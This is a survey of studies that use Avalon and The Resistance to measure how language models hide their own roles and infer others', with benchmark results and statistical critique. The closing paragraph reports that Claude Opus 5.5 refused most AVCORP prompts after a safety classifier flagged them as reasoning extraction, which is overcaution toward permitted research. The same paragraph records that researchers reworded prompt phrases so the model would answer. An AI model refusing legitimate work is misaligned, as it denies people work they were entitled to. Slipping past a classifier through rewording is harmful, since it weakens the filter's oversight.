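# Avalon and The Resistance as tests of how language models hide roles and infer them

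## The rules of Avalon and what each role knows

The Resistance is a party game for five to ten players in which a few secret saboteurs know one another, while the majority do not know whom to trust. Don Eskridge designed the game, released in 2010, and its 2012 variant, The Resistance: Avalon, which moves the story to King Arthur's court and gives some characters private knowledge. Both are "social deduction" or "hidden-role" games, like Mafia and Werewolf. Players stay in the game until the end, whereas Mafia eliminates them during play. The game also produces hard evidence, because a failed mission proves that at least one saboteur went on it.

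Since 2023 researchers have had language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) play Avalon or read records of it. Winning takes both role inference, which is working out another player's side or exact role from public evidence, and role concealment, which is speaking and acting so that others do not infer one's own role. The experimenters know who held which card, so they can mark every guess right or wrong. When a model loses, however, the win rate doesn't show whether it misjudged who was evil or judged correctly and voted for a bad team anyway.

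### A game with five players

*AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tests a language model in a five-player form of the game, among players that follow fixed scripts. The good side has Merlin and two Servants, and the evil side has the Assassin and a Minion. Each player draws a role card and keeps it hidden. The two evil players then learn each other's identity, and Merlin learns which two players are evil.

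Up to five missions follow (some papers call them quests). For each one, a leader proposes a team, with two players on the first mission, then three, two, three and three. The players discuss the proposal, then all five vote openly and simultaneously. The team goes on the mission if at least three approve. Otherwise, the next player becomes leader and proposes a team. Each member of an approved team secretly plays a pass or a fail. Good players must play a pass, while evil players may play either. The mission fails if anyone plays a fail, and everyone learns how many fails were played but not who played them.

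The evil side wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and the evil side still wins if the guess is right. The Resistance has no Merlin or Assassin, so its good players all start equally ignorant and win as soon as a third mission succeeds. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calculates that adding Merlin, even along with the Assassin, raises the good side's chance of winning under optimal play from 3 in 10 to 2 in 3 when players can also send each other private messages.

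Studies use different rules for when players keep rejecting teams. Light and colleagues let the fifth proposal for a mission go ahead without a vote. In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019), Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a program that plays five-player Avalon without conversation. In their version, the evil side wins the game after five rejections. Under either rule, good players cannot keep voting no until someone proposes a team with no evil players.

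The team sizes make winning harder for the good side than it first appears. In a five-player game, only the first and third missions take two players, so at least one of the good side's three successes has to come from a team of three. There are ten possible teams of three, and only one has no evil member. The good side must therefore send exactly its own three members on a mission, unless the evil players on a team choose to let the mission succeed.

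### Who knows what at the start

Six-player games usually add Percival to the good side and replace the Minion with Morgana. The last two columns of the table show how many pairs of players could be the two evil ones, given what a player in that role knows.

| Role | Side | Knowledge at the start | Possible evil pairs, five players | Possible evil pairs, six players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | Good | Own role only | 6 | 10 |
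| Merlin | Good | Which players are evil | 1 | 1 |
| Percival | Good | Which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which | not in play | 6 |
| Minion | Evil | The other evil player | 1 | not in play |
| Morgana | Evil | The other evil player; she looks like a possible Merlin to Percival | not in play | 1 |
| Assassin | Evil | The other evil player; may name Merlin at the end | 1 | 1 |

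Some studies include two more evil roles, Mordred and Oberon. Merlin is not told that Mordred is evil. Oberon does not know who the other evil players are, and they do not know that he is one of them.

Five players can form ten possible evil pairs. A Servant can rule out the four pairs that include himself, which leaves six. There are more possibilities when exact roles are counted. Serrino and colleagues count 60 ways to deal the cards, because Merlin can be any of the five players, the Assassin any of the remaining four, and the Minion any of the remaining three, with the two identical Servants filling the other places. A Servant, who knows only his own card, has 24 possible deals to consider. Merlin has two, because he sees the evil pair but not which of them is the Assassin. Each evil player has three, one for every good player who might be Merlin.

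An Assassin who learns nothing during the game therefore picks correctly one time in three. The scripted Assassin of Light and colleagues, which guesses a good player at random, found Merlin in 33.3% of its attempts. Experienced humans seem to do somewhat better than chance. *InMind* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) recorded six-player games over voice chat, and the Assassin found Merlin in nine of the 22 that reached the final guess, or 41%. A random guess among the four good players would succeed 25% of the time, but 22 games are too few to show how large the advantage is.

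Missions narrow the possibilities slowly. If a Servant goes on a two-person mission and it fails, his teammate must be evil, which cuts the six possible evil pairs to three. If he wasn't on the team, he can rule out only the pair in which both evil players stayed off it, leaving five. If a three-person team without him fails with one fail card, he learns nothing about who is evil, because any two evil players among the other four would include at least one member of that team. A successful mission doesn't prove anyone's role either, since evil players can play success cards too. A Servant therefore has to learn much of what he can from how people vote and what they say.

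### Beliefs about other players' beliefs

Merlin knows from the start who is evil, which the Servants have to work out. His difficulty is judging what other players believe about him. A first-order belief is what a player thinks about the facts, such as who is evil. A second-order belief is what a player thinks another player believes, including what the other player believes about him. Both draw on theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others and to reason from them.

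If the leader proposes a team that includes the Minion, Merlin can tell from his first-order belief alone that the team is bad. Telling the others outright would help the Servants, but the Assassin would also hear it and wonder how he knows. So Merlin has to work out what the Assassin would conclude from a statement before he makes it. One reasonable check is whether a Servant could have said the same thing based only on the public record.

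*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that, while playing Merlin, objected to a team by announcing that it was Merlin and knew the team contained an evil player. This is a leak, a statement that reveals a role or private knowledge the speaker needed to hide, and it makes Merlin an easy target for the Assassin.

Leaks can be much subtler. Light and colleagues sketch a discussion in which a team of three has failed with a single fail card, which proves only that at least one member is evil. Player 3, who was on the team, argues from the votes that both of his teammates are evil and proposes a team without them. He cites only public evidence and never claims to know anything more. He is right about both, and the Assassin promptly names him as Merlin because the analysis was too good for a Servant.

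Papers number these levels differently. Wang and colleagues use "first-order" for what an agent infers about other players from its own viewpoint, mainly their roles, and "second-order" for what the others believe about the agent. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "first-order" for what player X believes and "second-order" for what X wants the listener to believe, and why.

### Why both sides have to mislead

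Two evil votes out of five are not enough to approve a team, so a team that includes an evil player needs the vote of at least one good player. No good player would knowingly vote for such a team. Evil players therefore have to mislead the others about which side they are on, even if they never say anything false.

An evil player also has to choose when to sabotage. If he sabotages a two-person mission, a good teammate knows at once that he is evil. The other players know only that one of the two is guilty, and the two will accuse each other. If he lets the mission succeed, he stays hidden but gives the good side one of the three successes it needs.

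On the good side, Merlin misleads whenever he acts less certain than he is. His votes can reveal his role as easily as his words, since a player who rejects every team with an evil member and approves every team without one soon stands out. If the game includes Percival, he has to protect Merlin while working out which of two candidates is Merlin, and Morgana tries to make him think it is her.

Servants have no private knowledge to protect, but their side can still lose if they play honestly. If two of the three good players are obviously ignorant, the Assassin finds Merlin by elimination. Light and colleagues describe a common strategy in which Servants pretend to have hidden information so that the Assassin guesses one of them instead. This can mislead the other Servant, who hears the same false hints and may believe them.

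### How a language model takes a seat

Experimenters present the game to language models as text. At each turn, Light and colleagues give the model the rules, its role and private knowledge, a summary of the game so far, the current discussion and a request for an action. The model replies in ordinary sentences. When choosing a team, for instance, it may answer that it would like players 1, 3 and 4, and a second model converts that answer into a list the game software can use. During discussion, the model's reply becomes the player's statement, which every other player receives as part of the record.

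That text limits what the model can work out. Light and colleagues gave their models the mission results but not each player's votes, to match the scripted players, which ignore votes. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, also supplied the vote records and the full discussion, and in some games notes that the models had written about one another after earlier games. A model that misses a suspicious vote has therefore overlooked something only in Ellawela's set-up, because Light and colleagues' models could not see the votes.

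Instructions can also conflict with the game. Light and colleagues told their models that players should rarely reveal their true identity, but also told each model not to "pretend to be other roles throughout the game". A model that took the second instruction literally could hardly play an evil role.

### The versions researchers have studied

Studies of Avalon use different versions of the game. Besides the works above, *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), a study of persuasive speech, uses the five-player game with Merlin and the Assassin. *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023) uses six players with Percival and Morgana. Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) also use six players with these roles in *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*. They collected 20 games that humans played over typed chat and had language models guess the roles.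 Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) keep six players but remove every special role in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*.

| Work | Players | Special roles |
|---|---|---|
| Light and colleagues | 5 | Merlin, Assassin |
| Serrino and colleagues | 5, without conversation | Merlin, Assassin |
| *The Stackelberg Speaker* | 5 | Merlin, Assassin |
| Ellawela | 5 in most games, up to 10 in others | Merlin, Assassin; more roles in larger games |
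| Wang and colleagues | 6 | Merlin, Percival, Morgana, Assassin |
| *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* | 6 | Merlin, Percival, Morgana, Assassin |
| Stepputtis and colleagues | 6, all human | Merlin, Percival, Morgana, Assassin |
| Li and colleagues | 6, all human | Merlin, Percival, Morgana, Assassin |
| Saad and colleagues | 5 | None |
| Rahimirad and colleagues | 6 | None |
| Carminati and colleagues | 5 and 6, solved mathematically | From none up to Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana |

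A six-player game has four good players and two evil ones. The five missions take two, three, four, three and four players, in that order, and a proposed team needs four votes to be approved. These numbers differ from those in a five-player game, so win rates from the two are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

Removing Merlin makes a bigger difference. With no Assassin trying to identify Merlin at the end, good players can say everything they think, and only evil players have to hide anything. Rahimirad and colleagues left Merlin out because they wanted to study how an agent detects deception rather than how it produces it, and their agent plays only on the good side. Saad and colleagues also arrange the votes so that every proposed team passes, which means players can still use votes as evidence but can't use them to stop a mission. Good results in games like these are evidence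 that a model can infer roles, but they don't show whether it could play Merlin without revealing its role.

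## AvalonBench: a language model among scripted players

AvalonBench has a language model play Avalon with four scripted bots. A fifth bot can take the model's seat to provide a baseline for comparison. In 2023, Light and colleagues used the benchmark to test GPT-3.5-turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time, and the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS under the title *From Text to Tactic*. Both models are long obsolete and their scores are only of historical interest, but the design is still useful because it records whom a model believed to be evil as well as whether it won.

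### The engine and the model's turns

The game engine is a program that enforces the rules, prompts the players for their decisions and records every move. The players talk before each team choice and again before the Assassin's guess. In each discussion, the leader speaks first and last, and the other players speak once each in a fixed order.

A game usually has 15 to 20 rounds of talk, which can come to 5,000 words even if nobody says more than two sentences at a time. That was too much for GPT-3.5 to take in at once, so the model keeps a summary. After each mission it reads the old summary, the latest discussion and the mission's result, then writes a replacement. It no longer has access to any earlier remark that the new summary leaves out. Light and colleagues print a summary by a model playing Merlin that lists three players as good, including itself, and names player 4 as the Minion.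 It says player 1's role is still unknown, even though player 1 could only be the Assassin and the model's instructions had listed both evil players.

The model writes out its reasoning before each decision (chain of thought) and is given no worked examples. A separate parser, always GPT-3.5, converts the answers into moves because the models didn't keep to a fixed format. The parser worked every time in pilot runs, so garbled output is unlikely to explain the losses described below.

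Some of the moves rest on a misunderstanding of the game. In one printed example, a Servant leading a mission picks itself and player 3 so that "both Good and Evil players are represented", which it considers a fair way to evaluate them. Good players want no evil players on the team. Better guesses about who is evil would not have helped this model, because it intended to include an evil player.

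### The four scripted players

Three of the four bots know the sides from the start and follow very simple rules. The Minion and the Assassin vote for every team that has an evil member and against every other team. When either of them leads, it proposes itself and a random selection of other players. The Assassin plays a fail on every mission it joins, and the Minion does too unless the Assassin is on the same team. Merlin proposes and approves only teams with no evil players, and does nothing to hide what it knows. Light and colleagues point out that any Assassin that watched the votes would easily find this Merlin, but the scripted Assassin ignores them.

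The voting rules give a model playing a Servant a lot of influence. Both evil bots vote against a clean team, so the team needs the votes of all three good players. The model can block it by mistake, unless it is the fifth proposal, which goes ahead without a vote. A team with an evil member already has two votes, so one mistaken yes is enough to approve it. Human evil players are less predictable. Light and colleagues describe a common strategy in which they vote unremarkably and let early missions succeed to win trust.

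The evil bots always vote for a mission to fail, so any mission with one of them on it fails. A successful mission in this benchmark therefore proves that everyone on the team is good, which it would not prove in a game among people. The model's instructions don't mention this, and the script for the Servant, the one bot that has to work out who is evil, doesn't rely on it either.

### What the scripted Servant rules out

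The scripted Servant keeps a list of every possible pair of evil players and treats them all as equally likely. After a failed mission, it removes each pair that could not have produced that number of fails. It then proposes, and votes for, the teams most likely to have no evil members. If teams are tied, it prefers one that contains the last successful team or forms part of it. It ignores votes and discussion.

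Light and colleagues illustrate the rule with players numbered 1 to 5, in which player 3 is the scripted Servant, player 1 is Merlin, and players 2 and 5 are evil. Player 3 starts with six possible evil pairs among the other four players. A two-person team that includes player 3 has no evil members in three of the six cases, while one without player 3 has none in only one case, so player 3 votes only for teams that include itself.

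The others send players 1 and 2 on a mission anyway, and one fail card turns up. Player 3 can now cross out the pair 4 and 5, since that would make both members of the failed team good. It has to keep the pair 1 and 2, because one of two evil players might have chosen to pass the mission. That leaves five pairs: 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 2 and 5. The next mission takes three players.

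| Team | Clean only if the evil pair is | Chance of being clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 and 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2 and 4 | 1 in 5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 and 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 1 and 4 | 1 in 5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 and 2 | 1 in 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 |

Any three-person team without player 3 must include an evil player, because only two of the other four are good. The bot would therefore vote for any of five teams, each four times as likely to include an evil player as not. In this deal, only the team of 1, 3 and 4 is all good. Both evil bots vote for the other four teams because each has an evil member, and player 3's vote gives those teams a majority. It's not surprising that a good side made up entirely of bots loses most of its games.

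The example also shows that ranking individual players correctly isn't enough to find a good team. Players 1 and 2 each look more suspicious than players 4 and 5, because each is evil in three of the five remaining pairs, compared with two for each of the others. Yet a team with players 4 and 5 has no evil players only if 1 and 2 are both evil, which is just one of the five pairs. Swapping one suspect in for either 4 or 5 gives a team that also has no evil players in one of the five pairs.

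### How the benchmark measures beliefs

For the Assassin, Light and colleagues report how often the evil side wins, split into wins from three failed missions and wins from naming Merlin. They also report the share of the Assassin's guesses that correctly name Merlin. For a Servant, they report the good side's win rate and a measure they call deduction accuracy.

To get the deduction accuracy, they ask the model for the probability that each of the five players is good. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as a verdict of "good", and anything lower as "evil". The score for one Servant is then

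accuracy = (c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 5

where each c is 1 if the verdict on that player is right and 0 if it is wrong. The measure concerns sides only. A Servant gets full marks without knowing which of the good players is Merlin.

A model can score 60% on this measure without knowing anything about the other players' roles. It rates all five players, including itself, and the prompt allows an answer of 0.5 when it isn't sure. Answering 0.5 for everyone counts as calling all five good, which is right for three of them. A Servant that rates itself good also scores 60% on average if it picks two of the other players at random as evil, or if it flips a coin for each of the other four.

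In the worked example, player 3 would rate players 1 and 2 as 40% likely to be good and players 4 and 5 as 60% likely. It would be right about itself, player 2 and player 4, and wrong about player 1 (Merlin) and player 5, for a score of 60%. Its expected score across the five pairs of evil players it still considers possible is 68%, so sound reasoning from one failed mission improves on blind guessing by only eight percentage points.

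### Results in the Servant's seat

All figures in the table are percentages.

| Player in one Servant's seat | Good side's wins | Deduction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted Servant | 38.2 | 71.8 |
| GPT-3.5, no discussion | 11.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-3.5, with discussion | 22.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama 2, with discussion | 13.3 | 68.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the bot and GPT-3.5 without discussion, since both had only the mission results to work from. The model's verdicts were about as good as blind guessing, while the bot used the same results to reach 71.8%. GPT-3.5 evidently didn't eliminate possibilities as the bot does, and its wrong beliefs could explain much of its poor record.

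With discussion, by contrast, the model's verdicts were slightly more accurate than the bot's, but its side won far less often. Light and colleagues conclude that the models could work out identities from the discussion but were "unable to synthesize this information into making better decisions". The figures support this conclusion less firmly than they seem to.

An accuracy of 76% means an average of 3.8 correct verdicts out of five. The typical game therefore includes a mistake, and one mistake can spoil a team of three. The bot and the model may also make different kinds of mistakes. Showing that the model voted against its own beliefs would require comparing each vote with the probabilities the model gave at that moment, which Light and colleagues don't report doing. They also average a game's score over its Servants, but don't make clear whether the other Servant, a bot, counts towards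 the model's 76.0%.

The two accuracy figures also don't compare players with the same evidence, because the bot's 71.8% comes from mission results alone. The bots have no language of their own, so in games with discussion, a copy of the model under test spoke for each of them. The copy was given its bot's role but had no influence on the bot's moves, so a scripted Merlin could praise a team and then vote against it. The talk often revealed the bots' roles but was a poor guide to their next moves.

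The voting record, which the models never saw, would have revealed a lot in a game with these bots. The evil bots vote for every team with an evil member, so anyone who votes against a team that then fails must be good. If such a team was approved by exactly three votes, including the model's own, the other two must have come from the two evil players. A model would have had to notice the bots' habits to use this, which it couldn't do without seeing the votes.

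### Results in the Assassin's seat

The figures are again percentages. The last column shows how often the Assassin was right in the games that reached the final guess.

| Player in the Assassin's seat | Evil side's wins | Wins by missions | Wins by naming Merlin | Accuracy of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted Assassin | 61.8 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 33.3 |
| GPT-3.5, no discussion | 26.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
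| GPT-3.5, with discussion | 66.7 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2, with discussion | 30.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

With discussion, GPT-3.5 won more often overall than the bot, and all of its wins came from the final guess. The good side completed three missions in every game, even though a scripted Minion was trying to stop it. Part of the reason may be that the Minion plays a pass whenever the Assassin is on the same team, so the mission succeeds if the model also passes. Light and colleagues don't report which cards the model played, so it could have been holding back until the final guess or failing to sabotage. Deliberate restraint is hard to believe as a general explanation, because without discussion the model also won fewer missions than the bot and had nothing to gain by waiting. In those games it guessed right only about one time in twelve, well below the one in three expected from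 a random choice among the good players.

The Assassin's 66.7% accuracy with discussion is twice the random rate, but this may be due as much to Merlin revealing its identity as to the Assassin's skill at inferring it. Merlin in these games was a bot with GPT-3.5 speaking for it, and Light and colleagues suspect that the models gave away identities quickly when they talked. Llama 2's 30.0% is close to the random rate.

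These games did not test whether the Assassin could conceal its role. The good bots ignore everything said to them, so a model could announce that it was the Assassin without hurting its chances. For the same reason, a model playing a Servant could not persuade anyone. The models could still benefit from listening.

### How far to trust the numbers

Light and colleagues ran 30 games with GPT-3.5, 10 with Llama 2, and 1,000 with bots in every seat. The two baseline rows come from the same 1,000 games, so 61.8% and 38.2% add up to 100%.

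Several of the other percentages don't fit the stated number of games. GPT-3.5 can't have won 11.1% of 30 games as a Servant, because three wins would be 10.0% and four would be 13.3%. A rate of 22.2% is also impossible with 30 games. Both figures would fit 27 games, with three and six wins, so perhaps a few games failed and weren't counted. Missing games can't explain Llama 2's 13.3%, because no number of wins in ten games or fewer gives that figure. The 8.0% accuracy of GPT-3.5's guesses without discussion is also slightly off. If it won six of 30 games by missions, it made 24 guesses, and two correct guesses would be 8.3%.

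The samples are also small. A win rate of 22.2% in about 30 games is compatible with a true rate from roughly 11% to 40%, so the much-quoted gap between 22.2% and the bot's 38.2% could be chance. The gap without discussion is less likely to be chance. The model's four-point lead in deduction accuracy amounts to about six verdicts out of 150, if it gave five verdicts in each of 30 games.

### GPT-3.5 in every seat

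Light and colleagues also ran 60 games of self-play, in which GPT-3.5 took every seat and the players could talk. The evil side won 83.3% of them, 48.3% by failing three missions and 35% by naming Merlin. These percentages fit 60 games, corresponding to 29 evil wins by missions, 21 by naming Merlin, and ten wins for the good side.

The good side therefore completed three missions in each of 31 games, but then lost 21 of them (68%) when the Assassin correctly identified Merlin. The Assassin's accuracy was almost the same against the scripted Merlin who spoke through GPT-3.5. The models in both sets of games lacked the voting record, so Merlin most likely gave himself away by what he said. Evil players also gave away their roles, as examples in a later section show, but in these games the other players could at least react.

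GPT-3.5 as the Assassin never won by missions against scripted good players in games with discussion, but evil teams won that way in almost half of the games where GPT-3.5 played every role. The second evil player also differed, since a bot held that seat in the games against scripted players, but the most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 was much worse than the scripted rule at keeping evil players off teams. On the benchmark's project page, Light and colleagues compare the imbalance with that among "rookie human players", though they give no human figures there.

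### Later runs and newer models

Light and colleagues later moved the benchmark to the code of AgentBench, a wider collection of tests for language models acting as agents, and posted two new runs against the bots. GPT-3.5-turbo won 15% of its games with a deduction accuracy of 54%, and GPT-4-turbo won 20% with 55%. They don't name the role the models played, but deduction accuracy is a measure for Servants. Both accuracies are below the 60% that a model would get by calling everyone good, so these runs give no evidence that the models judged well but played badly. Each model attempted only 20 games, one of which failed for GPT-3.5, and the difference in wins is one game.

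*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) used the benchmark to compare ways of helping a model plan as Merlin, with 100 games per method. GPT-4 won 21% of games with the same reason-then-act prompting that Light and colleagues used. It won 38% when it simulated 30 continuations of the game before each move, a method called LATS, but only 22% with five simulations. Strategist, a search method designed for Avalon, reached 42%.

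Hong and colleagues' own method won 47% of its games. They first recorded 2,500 games between bots, in which GPT-3.5 generated the dialogue, and trained a small network on them to estimate how likely a given outcome is if Merlin follows a given plan. During play, GPT-4 writes a plan and four possible outcomes, two good and two bad. It then receives the network's estimate for each outcome and can revise the plan. In one example, GPT-4's first plan was to accuse player 2, who had been identified to it as the Minion. The network estimated an 8% chance that player 2 would change the team and a 26% chance of assassination, and GPT-4 dropped the accusation and supported the proposal.

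The improvement over plain prompting is too large to be luck, though the difference between 47% and 42% could be chance in samples of 100. The gain over plain prompting depended on both parts of the method. The win rate fell to 25% when the network gave a single chance of winning instead of estimates for particular outcomes, and to 28% when GPT-4 chose among several plans without revising any of them. All of these players knew from the start who was evil, so Hong and colleagues improved how GPT-4 used that knowledge.

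The opponents limit what we can learn about hiding from these scores. If the Assassin still guesses at random, as Light and colleagues describe, the good side can't win more than two games in three on average, however well Merlin plays. Keeping quiet about the Minion would then protect nothing, and supporting his team would only lose the good side a mission. The baselines also differ, since the scripted Merlin won 21.4% of Hong and colleagues' 2,500 games, while the good side won 38.2% of Light and colleagues' all-bot games. Hong and colleagues don't explain the difference, so a score of 47% in one study shouldn't be compared with 38.2% in the other.

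GPT-4 appears to be the latest model with published scores against the original bots. More recent work mostly replaces the bots with other language models. Ellawela did this to study groups that meet repeatedly, which single games against bots that follow fixed rules can't show.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tested newer models in a game with the same five roles, but against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and apparently in a different engine. They focused mainly on COS-PLAY, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B that they trained to build and reuse a collection of written strategies. The table gives win rates in percent.

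| Model under test | All games | On the good side | On the evil side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0 | 28.1 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 37.5 | 44.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.0 | 31.2 | 55.6 |
| COS-PLAY | 39.0 | 26.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 30.0 | 18.5 | 53.8 |

Every model did better on the evil side, as GPT-3.5 did in self-play. The margins of error are 9 to 14 percentage points across all games and up to 21 for a single side, so the four models with win rates between 39% and 42% can't be told apart. GPT-5.4 held every seat in its games, so its win rates on the two sides should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 144%. Either chance played a large part or the seat under test differed in some way from the others.

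These percentages can't be compared with AvalonBench's because the opponents differ. A 28% win rate against GPT-5.4 may reflect much better play than 38% against bots that sabotage every mission they join. Wu and colleagues also report wins without measuring what the models believed, so a model that lost on the good side may have misjudged who was evil, or may have known and voted badly.

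## Inferring roles from the record of a game

Researchers can test how well a language model infers roles separately from how well it plays. They give it the written record of a game up to some point and ask it to name the players' roles. The model doesn't have to choose a team or hide a role of its own, so poor play can't explain its wrong answers.

The difficulty of inferring roles depends on whose viewpoint the model takes. An outsider reading a six-player game starts with 15 possible evil pairs, compared with 10 for a Servant in the same game.

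### Twenty games played by people

Stepputtis and colleagues recorded 20 six-player games among 30 people who already knew the rules. The players typed in turns through a browser, so the 2,384 messages contain everything they said to one another. An average game took 72 minutes. The evil side won 13 games, four by failing missions and nine by naming Merlin. The Assassin was right in nine of the 16 games that reached the final guess (56%), compared with 25% for a random guess.

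A reader can infer almost nothing about roles from some of the talk. In one opening round, the leader proposed a team of himself and the next player because, he said, he was good. Everyone agreed, and one player said that they knew nothing yet anyway.

Stepputtis and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to label every player as good, evil or Merlin from an outsider's viewpoint. They gave the models the chat, the game state (teams, votes and mission results), or both. In one setup, the input covered the whole game so far. In the other, it contained only the latest round of talk and the labels the model had chosen after the previous round. The second setup cut the average text to about a third of its length, which mattered for the models of 2023, but the model could no longer go back to earlier remarks.

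The scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the players a model calls evil who really are evil, and recall is the share of the evil players it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a game with two evil players, a model that names one of them and one good player as evil has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5. If it names both evil players and one good one, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.8. F1 gives partial credit for a list that includes a good player, even though a team chosen based on that list might be wrong.

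| Reader | Evidence | Evil, round by round | Evil, full history | Merlin, round by round | Merlin, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chat | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | Game state | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | Both | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | Chat | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | Game state | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | Both | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
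| People | Both | – | 0.72 | – | 0.33 |
| Random guess | None | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

For each game, three people who had not played in it read the record, and they were clearly better than any model at finding the evil players. With the full history, GPT-4 did no better than random guessing when it saw only the game state. It did much better with only the chat, and adding the game state to the chat helped only slightly. The votes may still have contained information that GPT-4 failed to use. Its prompt included little guidance, only that evil players tend to vote "irrationally".

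The Merlin scores are too noisy to rank the models and human readers. Stepputtis and colleagues kept 14 games for training and tested on the other six, which contain only six Merlins. Running each model ten times on each game doesn't add more Merlins. GPT-4 scores 0.36 with the chat alone but 0.05 when it is also given the game state, so its 0.36 is no evidence that it beat the human readers' 0.33.

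In a second task, the models knew which two players were evil, as the Assassin does, and had to name only Merlin. GPT-4's last guess was right in at most two of the six games, compared with three for the human players. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on the other 14 games named Merlin at some point in all six, which Stepputtis and colleagues count as beating people. However, random guessing scores 60% on that measure, and the trained model's last guess was right in one game.

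### AVCORP's generated games

Twenty games are also too few to train a model on. For AVCORP, a corpus published in November 2026, Saad and colleagues generated 250 games. Each game has three good and two evil players, with no special roles. One of the good players is the Investigator, who speaks last after each mission and names the players he suspects. The model must do the Investigator's reasoning.

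A program first generated everything in each game except the conversation. It assigned each of the ten possible evil pairs to 25 games, so a player's number gives no clue to their role. It then gave each game one of 20 sequences of mission results and chose leaders, teams and votes by rule. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each drafted a discussion to fit these events for almost every round, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the better draft, usually GPT-5.2's.

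Each of the four other players speaks once per round, using an assigned tactic at an assigned level of skill. The 37 tactics are arranged in a grid by how the speaker treats the truth and what the speaker wants socially. The table gives one example from each cell.

| Treatment of the truth | Cooperative (good players only) | Defensive (either side) | Opportunistic (evil players only) | Adversarial (evil players only) |
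|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Sharing evidence | Justifying oneself | Overstating one's contribution | Distracting with accurate details |
| Selective | Hedging with probabilities | Half-truths | Cherry-picking | Leaving out the fact that matters |
| Careless | Over-explaining | Vague filler | Technical jargon | Disruptive changes of subject |
| False | Honest mistakes | Deflecting blame | Accusing the accuser | Gaslighting |

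The Investigator's reasoning after each round is called a trace. For each other player, it gives the best explanation of their behaviour if they are good, the best explanation if they are evil, and one of five levels of suspicion. It also records a first-order belief about every player and, for strong suspects only, a second-order belief about what that player wants others to think. It ends with a public statement and a list of suspects.

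In the first round of one game, for example, a two-person mission fails. One good player blames an evil player, who deflects. The other good player is unsure, while the second evil player promotes themselves as a leader. The Investigator marks the accused player as a strong suspect and adds that this player expects the ambiguity to delay an accusation.

GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of each trace with different prompting methods, without seeing the roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one as the reference answer. The pair given in the chosen trace at the end of the game is exactly right in 233 of the 250 games (93.2%). This figure may be inflated because Claude, unlike GPT-5.4, saw the roles and picked the version closer to the truth whenever both met its other standards. But two human annotators who didn't know the roles reviewed 79 of these ties. One agreed with Claude on 77 and the other on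 78, so hindsight probably made little difference to the choice.

### Scores on the held-out games

Saad and colleagues kept 25 games for testing. A game counts as solved if the final list contains both evil players and nobody else. Naming two of the four candidates at random would solve about four of the 25 games (16.7%).

They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on the other 225 games. The model first learned to imitate the reference traces and then went through reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards outputs that score well on chosen measures. The best version also had to label each speaker's tactic.

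| Reader | Games solved, of 25 | Three-mission games, of 10 | Four-mission games, of 5 | Five-mission games, of 10 | F1 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, same prompt | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.72 |
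| Reference traces | 23 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0.96 |

All of these models did far better than chance. Their ranking is much less certain, because a score of 18 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 86%. Oddly, the untrained eight-billion-parameter model solved as many games as the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Either the test is a poor measure of general ability or 25 games are too few to show the difference between the two models.

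Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to continue in 16 of the 25 games. Anthropic's system classified the requests as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Saad and colleagues reworded seven phrases in the prompt, for instance replacing "reasoning trace" with "report". The model then answered every round.

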